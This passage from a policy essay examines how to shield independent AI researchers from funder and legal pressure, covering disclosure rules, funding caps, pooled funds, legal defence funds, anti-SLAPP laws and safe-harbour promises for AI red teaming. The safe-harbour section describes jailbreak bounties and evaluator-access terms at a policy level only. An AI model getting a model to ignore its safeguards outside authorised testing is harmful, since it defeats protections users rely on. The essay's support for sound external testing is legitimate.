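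Medicine has a better model in one respect, because disclosure doesn't depend on doctors remembering what they were paid. A 2010 US law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes them in a searchable database. A similar duty on AI companies could cover grants, consulting fees and credits.

For decades, US universities have had to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more a year from a single source. Many ignored this rule until the government began investigating them in 2019, after which they reported about $6.5 billion that they had previously left out.

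One objection is that disclosure can make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to reveal this gave more inflated advice than those who kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra inflation.

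But disclosure is useful when somebody can act on it. The guessers had no other adviser to turn to, whereas a journal editor who learns that a reviewer has a conflict of interest can choose another reviewer, and a ministry can look for a second study. Disclosure does little to protect the researchers themselves, since a university that openly takes a company's money can still drop the company's critics.

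### Caps, reserves and pooled money

A cap limits how much of a host's income may come from one source, so that no single funder can close it by leaving. US tax law contains a weak version. To count as a publicly supported charity, a nonprofit must generally get at least a third of its support from the public over five years, and each private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the nonprofit's total support. An institute funded by one billionaire will normally face the stricter rules for private foundations. But money from governments and other publicly supported charities counts in full, so an institute can pass the test and still depend on very few funders.

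A strict cap can be very expensive. Suppose an institute raises £2 million a year, with £1.2 million from one donor and £800,000 from everyone else. Under a 20% cap, it could accept only £200,000 from that donor. The cap would cut its budget by half to protect it from the risk of losing 60%. Poor universities face the same problem with overseas fees, because they have fewer other students and donors.

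A less strict rule would let the host keep the money but put everything above the cap into a reserve, which could pay salaries if the donor left. In this example, the institute could save £1 million in one year by spending only what the cap allowed, or over a longer period by setting aside half the excess. Neither version would have saved Laura Murphy's unit, because China and Hong Kong supplied far too little of Sheffield Hallam's income to reach any cap.

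Pooled funding separates the people who pay for research from those who choose the projects. The best example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set up in 1980 to study air pollution. Each has usually paid about half of the institute's core budget, but an independent board and scientific committees run the research.

The institute faced a serious test in the late 1990s, when industry groups attacked a Harvard study that the agency had used to justify tighter standards. The study had found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the cleanest. Harvard gave the confidential data to the institute, which commissioned an independent team to reanalyse it. In 2000 the team broadly confirmed the original finding, even though carmakers were paying for half of the institute's work.

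That is good evidence that a pool can produce results its funders dislike. But the two sides had opposite interests, so neither could easily influence the institute without the other noticing. A pool that only AI companies paid into would lack that check. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropic donors, announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research. An outside nonprofit ran it at first, but in 2025 the companies' own industry body took over. Companies are also unlikely to keep paying for frank tests of their products unless a law requires them to.

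Pooled money also doesn't give researchers access to data. In Social Science One, a programme for sharing Facebook data with academics, foundations supplied the grants and outsiders chose the projects, but Facebook still decided when to release the data and in what form. Academics waited almost two years for the dataset. AI companies keep similar control. In a 2026 pilot that let METR and other outsiders study how people used Claude, Anthropic paid for every analysis of its users' conversations and reviewed the output by hand before sharing it. Checking for private information was sensible, but in an adversarial study someone outside the company would need to do it.

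### Paying for lawyers, and ending lawsuits early

A legal defence fund pays for a lawyer who represents the researcher, not the university. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund has done this since 2011, starting with the climate scientist Michael Mann when a hostile group was trying to obtain his university emails. It now gives scientists free legal advice. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which started in 2023, helps people who look for flaws in software. Google gave it seed money, which could create a conflict of interest if Google threatened a researcher with legal action.

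Supporters can also raise money for a single case. In 2023 a Harvard professor filed a $25 million lawsuit against the university and three academics who had questioned her data on their blog, *Data Colada*. An online fundraiser brought in more than $300,000 for the bloggers, and a judge dismissed the defamation claims the next year. The bloggers were well known and had thousands of academic readers. An unknown research assistant can't count on strangers to donate, so a standing fund would help her more than the possibility of a fundraiser.

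Institutes could also insure each other. Suppose 40 of them each face a 5% chance a year of a lawsuit costing £3 million. Together they can expect two lawsuits a year, so each would have to pay £150,000 a year into a common fund. If the risks were independent, they would face five or more lawsuits in about one year in 20. But the risks may not be independent, because one company can go after several institutes at once, as OpenAI did with its subpoenas. A yearly payment of £150,000 is also probably far too much for a nonprofit with one employee, so larger members or foundations would have to subsidise the smallest.

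Laws can also make the lawsuits cheaper to defeat. A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a suit brought mainly to silence a critic. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, the defendant first shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least some merit, and usually can't demand the defendant's documents in the meantime. If the plaintiff fails, the claim ends and the defendant can recover legal costs. A plaintiff with reasonable evidence can pass this test, though critics worry that such laws could block people with real grievances.

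Ontario's anti-SLAPP law probably helped the Citizen Lab against Netsweeper, and California's helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate against X. These are only two cases. Where the plaintiff sues matters as much as the content of the law. Most US states have an anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one. The federal appeals court that covers Texas decided in 2019 that the state's law doesn't apply in federal courts, so Media Matters couldn't use it when X sued in federal court there. EU countries had until May 2026 to adopt protections for cross-border cases. England has provided for early dismissal only in disputes about economic crime, which might not cover a report on a company that sells face-recognition cameras.

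An anti-SLAPP law can't make up for weak evidence, so it should not have protected Sheffield Hallam's report on Smart Shirts. These laws also don't stop a foreign government from blocking a website or an AI company from closing an account.

### Safe harbour for tests of AI

A safe harbour is a promise, by contract or law, not to punish or sue researchers who test a system in good faith. Software companies have long made such promises to people who look for security flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people under the federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research.

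Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed extending the idea to tests of an AI model's behaviour. At the time, leading developers' terms of service forbade much of this testing. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts researchers were using for public-interest work. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if anyone knowingly infringed copyright at its expense, it would find them and collect the money.

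Under the legal part of the proposal, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules, and treats their tests as authorised under anti-hacking law. Under the technical part, it promises not to close their accounts, or to restore them after an appeal if it does. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise doesn't cover crimes, so a researcher who got a model to produce an illegal image could still face prosecution.

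Stanford HAI says that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. After reading a draft of the study, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, but the wording left the scope unclear. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then argued for such protection to American policymakers, noting that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

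The most important objection is that the company still decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised Meta and Anthropic for keeping that decision to themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic still kept "final and sole discretion" in its bug bounty policy, which rewards people who report flaws in its systems, though it said it would generally presume good faith in anyone who followed the rules. The policy also barred researchers from disclosing a flaw without Anthropic's written permission. The programme excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The three researchers who split up their requests would have had to email a separate address, and the policy's promise not to sue did not clearly cover them.

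Anthropic runs this programme through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside testers, but HackerOne disagrees with that approach. HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor is a standard text that other companies can adopt. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection afterwards over a disagreement. If the company and the researcher can't agree, they should look to accepted standards. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies that adopt the text also promise to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work.

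Adopting this promise doesn't change which systems a company lets people test, and under HackerOne's wording it doesn't bind third parties. If a developer adopted the text but ran its model on another company's computers, that company could still object.

OpenAI has opened more routes for reporting problems. OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety and abuse risks that don't qualify as security flaws. The next month it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous questions about biology. But it vetted the participants and put all their findings under a confidentiality agreement (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep that prompt secret, but a reward that depends on silence discourages university researchers from publishing, whereas a safe harbour would protect them when they publish.

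The firmest promise so far is in the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. Among other conditions, the evaluators must respect users' data and not cause serious danger. The company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless there are exceptional circumstances, such as when publishing would materially increase the danger.

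The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories, and says xAI signed the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta refused, claiming the code restricts innovation. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own evaluators, using criteria it writes and publishes itself. The code probably doesn't protect a researcher who tests the public version of a model with an ordinary account.

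American states have done less. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills, four of them now law, and finds that none has a safe harbour for security researchers who use an advanced AI model in authorised work. It also finds that the bills, by telling developers to guard against cyberattacks, give them another reason to refuse suspicious requests or block the people who make them. This could hurt both these researchers and those who test the model itself. Connecticut's law at least defines a cyberattack as something done without authorisation.

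Companies can protect researchers before legislators act. Brundage and colleagues want them to publish what testing they permit and promise not to retaliate by suing researchers or closing their accounts. For audits inside a company, Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbour into the evaluation agreement, though they accept that this makes the agreement slower and more expensive to negotiate. A large institute can bear the delay and expense more easily than a doctoral student.

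To address the problem of good faith, Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers and give them special access. That would stop a company from choosing only researchers friendly to it. But the university would be responsible for any misuse, so its general counsel would have a new reason to turn down the three researchers. Longpre and colleagues also suggest an independent appeals panel, which would avoid this problem because it would judge what researchers had done and would not have to vouch for them beforehand.

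Where a safe harbour applies, it also helps inside the university, because a general counsel can no longer object that the tests breached the company's terms, and publishing becomes less risky. None of these promises has yet been publicly shown to protect a paper that a company badly wanted to stop.

### Spreading the work across several hosts

A tenured academic can keep her university post and run her riskier projects through a separate nonprofit. The nonprofit's donors then can't threaten her salary, and the university can't close a project by withdrawing her permission to lead it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, set up the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop safer forms of AI. LawZero doesn't investigate companies, so it hasn't tested how well the arrangement withstands pressure. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn, which shows that a new legal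 entity doesn't necessarily bring new donors. Most of the nonprofit's staff will also lack tenure, and the university may limit how much time the professor spends there.

Several hosts can also publish the same work. In 2021 the nonprofit Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International coordinated 17 news organisations that jointly published findings about NSO's Pegasus spyware, so silencing one of them would have achieved very little. The Election Integrity Partnership gave research on rumours some of the same protection, since the University of Washington kept studying the subject after Stanford's group broke up. But the partnership also gave opponents more people to sue and subpoena.

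The agreement between the hosts has to specify who may publish. Suppose four hosts join a project and each independently has a 10% chance of backing out. If every host must approve the report, there is a 34% chance that at least one will block it. If any host may publish alone, the chance that all four will back out is only one in 10,000. Shared lawyers, a shared funder or students from the same country would make that chance much higher.

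A successor agreement would name a second host in advance and transfer the staff, data and unspent money to it if the first withdrew. Without one, the first host usually controls the move. A US federal medical grant can follow a scientist elsewhere only if the university gives it up, and Harvard kept the unspent part of a gift to Joan Donovan's project. In journalism, Forbidden Stories offers something close to a successor agreement by letting threatened reporters store their material securely, so that colleagues can finish the work if the reporters are jailed or killed. Scholars at Risk, a network, arranges temporary posts at other universities for academics in danger, many of whom are fleeing their own governments. An AI project could combine the two approaches by depositing its data with a second university that had already promised to employ the team for a year. The funder would have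 to write this into the grant at the start, while the first university still wants the money.

### Who is protected, and against whom

| Safeguard | Does it protect staff without tenure? | Against companies or states? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift rules | Only if the agreement protects the project's staff and money | Any donor that wants written control |
| Disclosure | Not directly | Mostly companies; foreign-gift reporting covers foreign states and other foreign sources |
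| Caps and reserves | Yes, if the reserve pays salaries | Both, if the threat is to take money away |
| Pooled funding | Until the grant ends | Mainly companies, since a government that pays can leave |
| Defence funds | Yes, for legal bills | Both |
| Anti-SLAPP laws | Yes, if someone sues them personally | Mainly companies and other private plaintiffs |
| Safe harbour | Yes, if its terms cover them | Only the company that made the promise |
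| Several hosts | Yes, if another host will employ them | Both, unless the hosts have the same weak point |

Few of these safeguards keep a researcher in her job. A university could do that by promising to extend the contracts of everyone on a project until a year after any dispute over it ends. If Stanford had kept its eight people for the 38 months of *Hines v. Stamos*, it would have paid about $5 million, based again on a guess of $200,000 per person per year. A one-year guarantee would have cost about a third of that and given the researchers time to find another host. A university could reasonably limit the promise to work that has passed an independent review of its methods, so that nobody could provoke a dispute to keep a job.

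A legal duty can have the same effect more cheaply, but managers can comply with it on paper by adopting a code on academic freedom and training staff in it, and still tell a professor, as Sheffield Hallam told Murphy, that insurance makes her project impossible. The duty is harder to evade if managers must give written reasons by a fixed date and an outsider can overrule them or publish a finding against them. England's new complaints scheme offers some of this, but a recommendation that arrives a year later won't help if the whole team has taken other jobs.
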